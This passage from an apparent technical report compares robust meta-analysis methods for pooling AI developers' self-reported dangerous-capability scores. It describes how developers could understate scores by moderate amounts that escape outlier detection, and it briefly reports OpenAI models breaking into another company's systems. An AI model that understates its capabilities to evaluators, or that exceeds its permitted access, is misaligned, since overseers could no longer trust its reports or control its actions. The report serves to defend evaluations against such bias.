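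The likelihood of a Student-t model with a known scale can have several peaks. *Asymptotics of the maximum likelihood estimator of the location parameter* (Okamura, 2025) proves that the highest peak converges to the true centre as the sample grows. The proof assumes that every observation comes independently from the same Student-t distribution. Three reports that share a fault violate that assumption. When the analyst estimates the centre and scale together, there is normally only one solution, and *Redescending M-Estimates of Multivariate Location and Scatter* (Kent and Tyler, 1991) gives conditions that guarantee this for ν of 1 or more. In the example, the single solution when ν is 4 is the misleading 32.6%, so having only one solution does not guarantee a good estimate.

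Bayesian software can fail in a similar way, because its random search may never cross from one peak to the other. Even a perfect search can give a misleadingly confident result. In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) simulated 100 values, half from a Cauchy distribution centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10. When they fitted a single Cauchy distribution with a known scale, almost all of the probability went to the peak on the right.

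Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which means running the analysis from widely spread starting points and weighting the results by how well each predicts held-out data. In their example, stacking gave the right-hand peak a weight of 0.52. Seven reports are too few to estimate such weights well. But Yao and colleagues also note that several peaks suggest no single parameter value could have produced the data, and this warning is useful even with seven reports. The sensible next step is to find out what the three low testers have in common.

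### Moderate biases and strategic reporting

The analysis so far has assumed that bad reports are wildly wrong. But a report's influence on the pooled estimate peaks at √ν scale units and then fades, so a developer that wants to lower the estimate does best with a moderate error. Desgagné describes the same rise and fall in models with heavier tails. *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard, 2016) gives a regression example in which the model counts an observation fully up to a value of 32.5 and essentially excludes it beyond 38. A strategic developer would aim for a value between those two thresholds.

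Several moderate biases can add up without making any report look like an outlier. Suppose honest testing would give seven results averaging 43.5%, but three developers publish only the lowest score from five prompts. As in the earlier example of selective reporting, this makes their results about 3.5 points too low on average. The seven published results might then be 39, 40, 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45%. The mean is 42%, and so is the Student-t estimate for every ν, because the results are symmetric. The heavy-tailed model removes none of the 1.5-point error, and τ is zero, so the reports appear to agree perfectly.

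The Student-t model also does little to correct larger biases. If the three developers report 36.5, 37.5 and 38.5%, each 6 points too low, the mean falls to 40.9% and the Student-t estimate with ν = 4 falls to 41.1%. The estimated τ is again zero, and the lowest weight is 0.79, far above the 0.43 at which tMeta would flag a report. With the scale fixed at 3, three coordinated developers could lower the estimate most by reporting about 34.5%, which would reduce it by 3.0 points, compared with only 1.1 points in the example with 14, 15 and 16%.

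An understated standard error makes a moderate bias more damaging. In the earlier example with six agreeing reports, a seventh with a standard error of 3 points could lower the estimate by at most 0.7 points. If the seventh developer instead claims a standard error of 1 point and reports 39.3%, just below the lowest of the other results, the estimate falls by 2.2 points. Estimating τ reduces the fall to about 1.3 points, which is still nearly twice the 0.7-point maximum.

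None of this requires bad faith, because a tester who stops elicitation slightly too early produces the same kind of moderate error.

Retesting only the flagged reports would miss these errors, so outside evaluators should also choose some models at random. If they retest two of the seven, they have a 71% chance of including at least one of the three biased developers. Even then, they might not detect the bias. If the report and the retest each have an independent standard error of 3 points, a 6-point bias is well within the range of chance. Retesting on the same questions would make the bias easier to detect, and reading the developer's logs might reveal that it ran five prompts and published the result from only one.

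### Conditions for a trustworthy estimate

A Student-t model protects the pooled estimate if four conditions hold:

- The wildly wrong reports are a small enough minority. They must number fewer than n/(ν+1) when the analyst estimates the scale, or fewer than half when the scale is fixed.
- Developers make their errors independently, so that one fault doesn't spoil several reports at once.
- The remaining majority is right on average. If most developers err in the same direction, the model follows them.
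- The stated standard errors are credible, or τ is large enough to make up for their defects.

Whether the biased reports will be few enough depends on how likely each developer is to publish one, as well as on the number of reports. Suppose each of seven developers independently has a 10% chance of publishing a wildly wrong result. The chance of two or more such results, which is too many for ν = 4 with an estimated scale, is 15%. The chance of four or more, which is too many for ν = 1, is 0.3%. If each developer's chance is 20%, these figures rise to 42% and 3%. Nobody appears to have measured the real rate for dangerous-capability tests, which is a reason to prefer a low ν or a well-supported prior on τ when there are few developers.

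Shared faults make it much more likely that several results will be wild at once. With independent 10% risks, the chance of three or more wild results among seven is 2.6%. If three of the developers hire the same contractor, and the contractor has a 10% chance of setting up the test badly, that chance rises to at least 10%. Shared software, prompts or graders would have the same effect. An analyst could treat results from one contractor as a single report, which reduces n but counts the independent evidence more accurately.

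Inaccurate standard errors can distort τ, the estimated spread between reports, even when they don't distort the pooled estimate. In the earlier example with six agreeing reports and one outlier that moved away without limit, τ settled at about 2.6 points with ν = 4. If the outlier's stated standard error is 1 point instead of 3, τ settles at about 5.3, because tMeta's equation for τ gives more weight to reports with smaller stated standard errors. The pooled estimate still returns to 43.5%, but its interval is wider than the six agreeing reports justify.

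## What happens when most developers err in the same direction?

Heavy tails can protect the pooled estimate from a minority of bad reports, but not from a common bias, which is an error that most or all reports share in the same direction.

### Why heavy tails don't help

If every report is too low by δ, any weighted average whose weights add up to 1 is also too low by δ:

Σ w_i(y_i − δ) = Σ w_i y_i − δ

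In a Student-t model, lowering every report and μ by the same amount δ leaves the distances between them unchanged. The weights, τ and the interval width therefore stay the same, and the pooled estimate falls by exactly δ for any ν.

Pooling can make the conclusion more misleading. Suppose every report is 6 points too low and has a standard error of 3. A 95% interval based on one report contains the true value about 48% of the time. An interval based on six reports is narrower and contains it only 0.2% of the time.

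Developers may also share only part of their error. If the errors in n reports have equal variances v and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.3, seven reports are worth only 2.5 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth no more than 3.3.

When most developers err in the same direction, a better analysis of the same reports cannot correct the error. *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (Zou and Ding, 2026) points out that, without restrictions on the biases, the estimates alone are not enough to tell a common bias from a shift in the quantity being measured.

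### Five weak tests and one good one

Suppose six developers run the same hacking test on their own models, and each model could solve 60% of the tasks with good elicitation. Five developers run it without a debugger and report 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22%. The sixth includes a debugger and reports 60%. Each report has a standard error of 3 points.

| Model | Pooled estimate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
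| Normal | 26.7 | 14 to 40 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 20.2 | 17 to 23 |

The Student-t model assigns about half a percent of the total weight to the only good measurement. Both intervals miss the true value, but the Student-t interval is much narrower and further from it.

An outside evaluator who retested only the sixth model would confirm the 60%, and readers might conclude that the sixth developer had the best model.

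### Why developers might share an error

Developers often use the same tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, so a flaw in one test's questions could affect several companies' results. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), SecureBio, which built the virology test, is also an outside evaluator for Anthropic. Its retests could therefore repeat the same flaw. Shared bias can also raise scores, for example if a public test's questions end up in every developer's training data.

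Similar elicitation habits are another likely cause of shared errors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares minimal scaffolds with the best ones that outside developers built for SWE-bench, a software engineering test. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Developers who tested only with a minimal scaffold would all have missed that gain. The gap was narrower in the institute's latest results.

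Developers also face similar commercial pressure to report low scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the safety policies of 12 companies. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers warn could let standards weaken across the industry.

These are reasons to expect some correlation, but nobody appears to have measured it for dangerous-capability tests.

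### When developers don't publish

Withheld results can produce a common bias even if every published result is accurate. Suppose that scores across the industry follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and that developers withhold every score above 55%, which is about 31% of them. The published scores then average 44.9%, and their standard deviation is only 7 points, so the developers also seem to agree more closely than they do.

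Reweighting the published results can't recover the missing ones. Given seven published scores, any formula that uses only those scores will give the same answer whether seven developers ran the test or ten ran it and three didn't publish their results.

A selection model adds an assumption about which results developers publish. If f(y) is the distribution of all results and π(y) is the probability that a developer publishes a result of y, the published results follow

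π(y)f(y) / ∫π(x)f(x)dx

In the example, an analyst who knows the standard deviation and assumes that developers withhold every result above 55% would recover the true mean of 50%, while one who assumes that they publish everything would estimate 44.9%. The analyst can't tell from a handful of reports which assumption is right, and so should give estimates under several assumptions.

Medical researchers look for bias by plotting studies' results against their precision. Asymmetry in the plot may show that journals or authors have favoured certain results. EASE's *Sources of dissemination bias* (2010) summarises work by Bowden, Jackson and Thompson that models several such processes together. With only seven AI developers, a plot like this would show very little. It could also miss the bias if a developer withheld a result because it was high, regardless of its precision.

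Knowing how many developers ran the test would help more. If seven published scores average 43.5% and three others are missing, the average of all ten must lie between about 30% and 60%, because each missing score is between 0% and 100%. That range is wide, but calculating it requires no assumption about why three developers did not publish their scores.

Even independent assessments can have such gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. URIBurner's summary of that report, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says any company could have left the exercise without public disclosure. If so, readers wouldn't know whether a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn.

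### Expert estimates of the bias

Analysts can put the bias into the model explicitly:

y_i = θ + β_i + e_i

Here θ is the quantity of interest and β_i is the bias in report i. Experts estimate the mean m_i and variance v_i of β_i. The analyst then uses y_i − m_i as the corrected result, with variance s_i² + v_i, and adds τ² to that variance to account for any remaining differences.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed a procedure for obtaining these estimates in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009). The assessors first define the question they want to answer and describe an idealised version of each study. They then list how each study departed from its idealised version, and how that version departs from the question. For each bias, every assessor marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it.

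Turner and colleagues applied this adjustment to eight studies of an injection that prevents harmful antibodies in Rhesus-negative pregnant women. It changed the odds ratio from 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) and almost tripled the variance on the log scale. The treatment still appeared effective, but the evidence was much less precise than the original interval suggested.

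An AI hacking test might measure how often a determined attacker could succeed with the model. The ideal test would use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, and give it good tools and many attempts. The hard part is judging how much each departure from this ideal lowers the score.

The pooled estimate's uncertainty also depends on whether the experts' uncertainty is shared between reports. If experts think weak elicitation lowered the log-odds in the five reports near 20% by 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected estimate is about 40%. The 95% interval is 30% to 52% if the biases are independent, but 20% to 65% if all five developers share one unknown bias. Only the second interval contains the true value of 60%.

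Turner and colleagues treated biases in different studies as independent, but acknowledged that the biases were probably positively correlated and that the studies therefore deserved less weight. For example, in *Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Fat Mass in Children*, a meta-analysis that used similar methods, the reviewers suspected confounding in all six studies.

Some bias models assume that the average bias is zero, so they cannot correct a bias that all the studies share. *A robust Bayesian bias-adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* (Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues, 2022) gives each study a quality score between 0 and 1 and divides the between-study variance by that score. Lower quality reduces a study's weight but never shifts its result. In four trials of the arthritis drug rituximab, varying the scores moved the expected log odds ratio between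 1.36 and 1.64, compared with 1.47 without adjustment. Varying the scores is a helpful check on how much study quality matters, but if every developer reports a result of 20%, the pooled estimate will stay at 20% whatever quality scores the analyst chooses. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* notes that earlier work on quality weights also assumes an average bias of zero.

### Estimating the bias from test features

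With enough reports, analysts could estimate the bias from the data:

y_i = μ + βx_i + random differences

Here x_i is 1 if the developer left out an important elicitation step and 0 otherwise, so μ is the expected score under good elicitation. In the six-developer example, this regression gives the right answer, 60%. But it gets μ entirely from the sixth developer's report, and it attributes the whole 40-point gap to elicitation even though the sixth model might have been better. If all six developers had left out the debugger, the regression couldn't have separated μ from β.

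Medical researchers reduce this problem by using much more evidence. *Label-invariant models for the analysis of meta-epidemiological data* (2017) uses 1,473 trials in 117 meta-analyses. On average, trials with inadequate or unclear methods in all three areas examined had odds ratios about 0.84 times those of sound trials.

*Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) uses such evidence to correct new meta-analyses. It assumes that trials with a low risk of bias are right on average and adds bias terms only to the others. Its data-based method also assumes that biases in a new meta-analysis resemble those in the old ones. Assessors can adjust the estimates for particular trials, but *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* (Turner, Rhodes and colleagues, 2020) found that experts' judgements and data-based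 estimates didn't always match well.

AI researchers have no comparable collection of tests. They would also need developers to describe their elicitation fully, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined contained a full description.

### One-sided and skewed errors

Weak elicitation only lowers scores, so an analyst might use an error distribution with a long tail on the low side:

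y_i = θ − u_i + e_i, where u_i is at least 0

The shortfall u_i could follow an exponential distribution, which makes small shortfalls more common than large ones, while e_i remains normal chance error. Economists use such models to estimate a firm's maximum possible output. Under this model, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ from the six reports is about 62%, compared with 20% under the Student-t model.

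That result depends on the assumption that only chance can make a score too high. If the sixth developer had left the answers where its model could find them, 62% would be far too high. The result also depends on at least one developer eliciting well. If all six reports were near 20%, the estimate of θ would be near 20% too, even if the true value were higher. Five independent shortfalls would be unlikely to fall within a few points of each other, so the close agreement between the low reports is some evidence that the shortfalls share a cause.

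Analysts can instead model the true values with a skewed distribution. In the back-pain trials that Noma and colleagues reanalysed, a few trials showed much larger benefits than the rest. The estimated average difference in pain was −1.4 points under a Student-t model, −3.2 under a normal model and between −3.1 and −5.3 under five skewed models. Two skewed models that fitted about equally well gave −4.0 and −5.3. A symmetric heavy-tailed model can therefore discount real effects in a long tail, but analysts may not be able to tell from the data which skewed model should replace it.

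### Setting a limit on the bias

An analyst who can't estimate the bias may still be able to set a limit on it. Zou and Ding keep the ordinary inverse-variance average and widen its interval to allow for any pattern of biases up to a chosen limit, B. With n equally precise reports, and a limit that isn't small compared with the standard error of the average, the 95% interval is approximately

average ± (B + 1.645s/√n)

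For six reports averaging 43.5%, each with a standard error of 3 points, allowing for a shared bias of up to 6 points in either direction widens the interval from 41–46% to 35–52%. Adding more reports reduces the uncertainty from random error but not the uncertainty from shared bias.

We can also calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. If the danger threshold is 50%, allowing a bias of up to 4.5 points is enough for the interval to reach it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (2017) develops a related calculation of how strong a bias common to all studies would have to be to reduce the share of large effects to a chosen level.

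The analyst can't determine from the reports what limit to choose. Zou and Ding suggest comparing each study with the average to roughly estimate the size of the biases, but warn that this can't detect a bias shared by all studies. When reports agree closely, the comparison suggests that a small limit is enough, even if all the reports are wrong.

### A worked example with independent retests

Independent retests can provide the missing information. Suppose six developers run the same test on six different models, and an evaluator retests three of the models, chosen at random, with better elicitation. Every result has a standard error of 0.2 on the log-odds scale.

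| Developer | Self-report (%) | Retest (%) | Self-report minus retest (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | none | |
| B | 20 | 38 | −0.90 |
| C | 30 | none | |
| D | 40 | 58 | −0.73 |
| E | 50 | 72 | −0.94 |
| F | 65 | none | |

The six self-reports average −0.63 in log-odds, or 35%. The three differences average −0.86, so these developers understated the odds of success by a factor of about 2.4. Subtracting that bias gives a log-odds of 0.23, or 56%.

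If all the developers share the same bias, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% interval of 49% to 62%. The interval from the self-reports alone was 31% to 39%. The corrected interval is wider, but the shared bias no longer shifts it if the retests are accurate.

The self-reports are still useful because they show how the other three models compare with the retested ones. An average of the three retests alone would depend heavily on which models the evaluator drew, so its standard error as an estimate for all six models would be about 0.37.

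The analyst can also apply the correction to a model that nobody retested. Developer F's 65% becomes 81%, with an interval from 72% to 88%. If the bias varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval widens to 65–91%. Three differences are too few to estimate that variation well, so the analyst should try several values for the standard deviation.

This method relies on the retests being right on average. If the evaluator's own elicitation lowers the log-odds by 0.3, the corrected average will be too low by the same amount, and a corrected figure of 56% will mean a true figure of 63%. The models to retest must also be chosen at random, or at least in a way unrelated to the bias. Developers who elicit well may be the most willing to accept a retest, in which case the correction will be too small for everyone else.

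### What outside evaluators can do in 2026

METR's February to March exercise came fairly close to this design, because one organisation assessed models from four developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which METR ran from August to October. However, the first exercise assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, and it wasn't designed to produce paired scores on biological or cyber tests.

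Outside evaluators are getting better access at some companies. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Accenture is also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators can examine such information, but readers may still be unable to check the evaluators' conclusions.

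Earlier visits inside companies were short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. The investigators couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

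Outside testers run most retests, often under severe time pressure. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

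An evaluator working under these restrictions may also fail to elicit a model's full abilities. If weak elicitation is the only important source of error, the correction is a minimum estimate of how much the developers understated their models' abilities.

Cost is another limit. An evaluation company told Axios that a harder version of one cyber test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

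Government institutes may have the best data for estimating a common bias. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, usually with ten attempts at each task. But the institute publishes mainly aggregated results and doesn't aim to compare particular models or developers, so outsiders can't match its scores to developers' self-reports. It also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. The institute could publish the average difference between its results and developers' own without naming any company, if it had run the same tests.

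Developers still largely decide who gets access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have deeper access, while many independent organisations have only public access or brief access before release. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

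Legal requirements are beginning to reduce this dependence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to commission annual audits. The Illinois audits check whether a company complied with the law, which is different from retesting its models. To estimate a common bias, evaluators would also need to choose which models to retest and to publish their results even when those results match the developer's.

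## How do Student-t models compare with other robust methods?

The seven-report example also shows how the Student-t model compares with other robust methods. Six parties report between 40% and 47% for one AI model, the seventh reports 15%, and each standard error is 3 points. The mean of the first six results is 43.5%. The calculations below keep the scale fixed at 3 unless noted.

### The median and Huber's estimator

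The median of the seven reports is 43%, half a point lower than the median without the seventh. It would still be 43% if the seventh report were 0% or 42%, because the median depends only on how many reports lie on each side of it. The shift is small partly because the middle reports happen to be only a point apart. When all seven reports are sound and normally distributed, the median is less precise than the mean, with a variance about 47% larger.

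A plain median ignores the standard errors. A weighted median uses them by giving each report a weight, adding up the weights from the lowest result to the highest, and taking the result at which the running total passes half of the total weight. With the usual weights of 1/s², where s is the standard error, a single report can determine the weighted median. If the tester who reported 15% states a standard error of 1 point, the weighted median is 15%, compared with 43.2% for the Student-t model. Weighting by 1/s instead gives 42%.

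Huber's estimator treats a report as the normal model does up to a distance of k scale units. Beyond that, the report's pull stays at k. The estimator minimises the sum of these penalties, where d is a report's distance from the centre in scale units:

d²/2 if |d| ≤ k, and k|d| − k²/2 otherwise

With the usual k of 1.345, the Huber estimator keeps 95% of the mean's efficiency in large normal samples. Its estimate for the seven reports is 42.8%. Any seventh report below about 38.8% would have the same effect on the estimate, so a wildly wrong report does no more harm than a moderately wrong one, but its influence doesn't shrink toward zero as it becomes more extreme.

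### Tukey's estimator and the choice of scale

Tukey's biweight estimator ignores distant reports completely. It gives a report the weight

(1 − (d/k)²)² if |d| ≤ k, and 0 otherwise

The usual k is 4.685, which again keeps 95% of the mean's efficiency. With a scale of 3, any report more than 14 points from the centre gets no weight, so the estimate is exactly 43.5%. Like the Student-t with a fixed scale, Tukey's estimator can have more than one solution, so the result can depend on the starting point.

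Tukey's method can't estimate its scale by maximum likelihood. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (Gagnon and Desgagné, 2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to estimate the scale from the median absolute deviation. The analyst finds each report's distance from the centre, takes the median of those distances and multiplies it by about 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation for normal data.

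This makes a big difference in the earlier example with three low reports (14, 15 and 16%) and four high ones (42 to 45%). The distances from the median, 42%, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 26, 27 and 28 points, so the scale is about 4.4. Starting from the median, Tukey's estimator then gives 43.5%. The Student-t model with ν = 4 gave 32.6% with its own scale estimate, but gives about 41% with a scale of 4.4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from how the analyst estimates the scale, and a Student-t analysis can use the same method. With seven reports, though, this scale depends on a single distance, so it is only a rough estimate.

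### The log-Pareto-tailed normal and density power divergence

The log-Pareto-tailed normal is a distribution with even heavier tails than the Student-t. Its density is

φ(d) if |d| ≤ c, and φ(c) × (c/|d|) × (ln c/ln |d|)^λ otherwise

where φ is the standard normal density. The analyst chooses how much probability to leave in the normal centre, and that choice fixes c and λ. With 90% in the centre, c is 1.64 and λ is 2.69. As a report moves away, its effect on both the centre and the scale disappears, whereas a Student-t model keeps a trace of it in τ.

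That guarantee applies only in the limit. The seven-report estimate is 43.4%, so the 15% report still has a slight influence. Moderate errors are a bigger problem. Gagnon and Desgagné note that just beyond c, this density falls faster than the normal density, so a report there shifts the estimate more than it would in the normal model. If the seventh report is 37.1%, the estimate falls by 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the mean.

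The density power divergence method changes the fitting criterion and leaves the model normal. *Robust Empirical Bayes Small Area Estimation with Density Power Divergence* (2017) writes out the criterion for a model with the same two levels as a random-effects meta-analysis. For each report, with density f_i, the analyst adds up

f_i(y_i)^α/α − ∫f_i(t)^(1+α)dt/(1+α)

and chooses the parameters that make the total as large as possible. As α approaches zero, this becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. When the scale is fixed, the integral doesn't depend on μ, and each report gets an extra weight of exp(−αd²/2). With α = 0.25, the 15% report's weight is about 0.00001. *Robust inference methods for meta‐analysis involving influential outlying studies* (2024) applies the method to medical trials and aims to handle several influential outliers at once.

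The table shows how far the estimate falls below 43.5% when the seventh report is 15%, and the furthest it can fall for any seventh report between 0 and 100%.

| Method | Fall at 15% (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.07 | 6.21 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Tukey, k = 4.685 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Density power divergence, α = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
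| Log-Pareto-tailed normal, 90% centre | 0.12 | 1.43 |

All the robust methods handle the 15% report well, and most of their estimates differ by much less than the standard error, which is more than a point. The methods that reject distant reports most firmly are slightly worse than the Student-t at resisting moderate errors. A developer who tried to lower the estimate with a plausible-looking result would have the least effect if the results were pooled by taking the median.

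### Beath's mixture of ordinary and outlying studies

Beath (2016), in *metaplus*, assumes that each study belongs to one of two groups with the same mean. A study comes from the outlying group, which has the larger spread, with probability p:

density of y_i = (1 − p) × N(μ, s_i² + τ₁²) + p × N(μ, s_i² + τ₂²), where τ₂ > τ₁

Here N(μ, v) is the normal density with mean μ and variance v. The model gives a pooled estimate and each study's probability of being an outlier, which is easier to explain than a Student-t weight. Fitted to the seven reports, it gives a pooled estimate of 43.4%. The 15% report's probability of being an outlier is nearly 1, and each of the other reports' is below 5%.

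Beath's example pools ten trials of CDP-choline, a drug tested for memory problems in older people. The normal model gives a pooled effect of 0.389 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. A model in which the true effects follow a Student-t distribution gives 0.195 (0.05 to 0.36), and the mixture gives 0.191 (0.06 to 0.35). One trial, published in 1983, is almost certainly an outlier, and including it at full weight doubles the apparent benefit.

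The mixture has two more parameters than the normal model: the probability of an outlier and the spread of the outliers. Baker and Jackson (2015), in *New models for describing outliers in meta-analysis*, point out that these are hard to estimate separately when there are few studies, because a handful of odd results could mean a few outliers with a huge spread or more outliers with a smaller one. They therefore tie the probability to the spread, which leaves one extra parameter. They also propose a skewed version with two extra parameters.

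Beath recommends the mixture when outliers are extreme, because a Student-t model will then fit poorly. Otherwise, Beath usually prefers the Student-t model because it is simpler. If the two fit about equally well, the mixture has the advantage of identifying the outliers.

### A test with planted outliers

Wang and colleagues compared six models on four medical datasets: the normal model, one in which the true values follow a Student-t distribution, Beath's mixture, Baker and Jackson's symmetric and skewed models, and their own tMeta.

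All six models agreed on the 16 magnesium trials. For the 17 studies of deaths among older men after hip fractures, the normal model's estimate was 1.36, while the others ranged from 1.20 to 1.25. tMeta and the model with Student-t true values both flagged the same study. The mixture flagged that study and another, and neither of Baker and Jackson's models flagged any.

In 70 trials of fluoride toothpaste, earlier analysts had found three outliers. tMeta, the mixture and the model with Student-t true values detected all three. They detected all four outliers after Wang and colleagues added a false study with an effect between 1 and 2, compared with a pooled effect of about −0.3. Baker and Jackson's skewed model detected only the false study, and their symmetric model detected none. With so many trials, the outliers hardly affected the pooled effect. The normal model gave −0.297 with the false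 study included, compared with −0.281 for tMeta.

The models differed most clearly in a test on the ten CDP-choline trials. All five robust models found the known outlier in the original data. Wang and colleagues then reduced that trial's stated variance to 0.01 and added a false trial with an effect of 60.

| Model | Pooled estimate | Outlier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.88 | not tested |
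| Student-t true values | 0.19 | known outlier |
| Beath's mixture | 5.88 | false trial |
| Baker and Jackson, symmetric | 5.88 | known outlier |
| Baker and Jackson, skewed | 0.48 | false trial |
| tMeta | 0.20 | none |

Detecting an outlier and limiting its influence are separate tasks. The symmetric model flagged the trial with an effect of 60, but that trial still badly distorted the average. The model with Student-t true values missed the known outlier yet gave a sensible estimate.

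The mixture's failure is surprising, since Beath recommends it for this situation. In the table in Wang and colleagues' preprint, the mixture has the same likelihood as the normal model. A mixture that put the false trial in its outlying group would fit these data far better, so the software probably stopped at a poor solution. Mixture models are sensitive to their starting values, and this run used 20. An analyst can catch such a failure by comparing the mixture's estimate with the median.

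These results favour tMeta, but its designers also planned the test. They planted outliers in only two datasets and tried one version of each, so we can't tell from it how often each method fails. An effect of 60 standard deviations is also so implausible that anyone could spot it without a model.

### A simulation that favours the normal model

Panagiotopoulou and colleagues were less enthusiastic. They found 24 alternatives to the normal model in 27 articles and tested 15 models, including versions of the normal one, in 22 scenarios. For each scenario, they simulated 1,000 meta-analyses of 14 or 26 trials. They drew the true effects from a normal distribution, a skewed one, or a mixture of two normal distributions with different means. They set the variance of these effects to be moderate or high, mostly 0.12 or 2.63.

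The average error in the pooled estimate differed little between models, but it was much larger for all of them when the true effects were widely spread. Beath's mixture and the models with Student-t true effects, as fitted by the metaplus software, tended to do worse than the others in those scenarios.

The models differed more in how often their 95% intervals contained the true mean. When the spread between studies (τ) was large, most fell well short of 95%. The only exceptions were normal models and models that sort studies into clusters, when used with a uniform prior that treated every τ from 0 to 10 as equally likely. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues also tried a half-normal prior with scale 1, which gives τ only about a 10% chance of exceeding 1.62, its true value in many of these scenarios. An analyst with few reports should therefore think about the prior for τ at least as carefully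 as about the tails.

Panagiotopoulou and colleagues advise starting with the normal model and using the alternatives as checks when the data look non-normal. They found similar patterns in extra simulations with five studies, and they consider a normal distribution reasonable for so few studies.

The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because they tested methods on different problems. Wang and colleagues planted results unrelated to the quantity of interest, so a good method had to ignore them. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues simulated studies that each soundly measured a real effect, and the target was the mean of all those effects. In that case, a model that gives less weight to unusual studies loses good information and may estimate something other than that mean.

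Suppose that 30% of the true effects are 0 and 70% are 1. The mean is 0.7, but a Student-t model with ν = 4 and an estimated scale would put μ at about 0.83 if there were little variation within each group. This higher estimate is an improvement if the smaller group consists of faulty tests, but an error if it consists of models that really are different. The choice of method for AI developers' reports therefore depends on which explanation is more likely.

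Both comparisons are incomplete. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues simulated no data from a Student-t distribution, which they acknowledge limits what the simulation can show about Student-t models, and they did not include tMeta. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the intervals contained the true value.

### Heavily contaminated data

Gagnon and Desgagné describe two real datasets in which heavy tails weren't enough to limit the influence of outliers. The first is from an experiment on how long rats took to cross a box after different numbers of electric shocks. The normal model fitted a line with a slope of −0.61, while a Bayesian version of Tukey's method gave a slope of −0.41 and a line that passed through most of the points. Outliers still strongly influenced the log-Pareto-tailed normal, even with the heaviest tails it allows. Student-t models with ν near 1 gave results similar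 to Tukey's, which surprised Gagnon and Desgagné because the Student-t has lighter tails than the log-Pareto-tailed normal. They attribute this to the Student-t's flatter shape in the middle.

The second dataset contains 55 insurance payment totals, and the model fitted to it has 20 parameters. The normal model's estimates were 1.09 away from Tukey's, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between coefficients, and the log-Pareto-tailed normal's were 0.79 away. The outliers influenced the Student-t models more than the log-Pareto-tailed normal. In one category, Tukey's method multiplied the predicted payment by 1.31 and the log-Pareto-tailed normal by 1.09. Desgagné introduced the log-Pareto-tailed normal, so bias against it is an unlikely explanation for these results.

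This is because Tukey's penalty stops growing beyond a fixed distance. No probability distribution can do the same, because its tails would have constant height and its total probability would be infinite. A heavy-tailed distribution can only reduce an outlier's weight gradually, which wasn't enough in these datasets because there were too many outliers and they were too close to the other points.

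With Tukey's method, Bayesian analysts have to estimate the scale separately and recalibrate the result. Without recalibration, the intervals would be about 2.2 times too wide in large normal samples. Gagnon and Desgagné don't expect such large differences when contamination is ordinary. For a small set of AI reports with two or three suspect results, Tukey's estimate and a Student-t model with ν = 1 are both useful checks on a Student-t model with ν = 4.

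### Software

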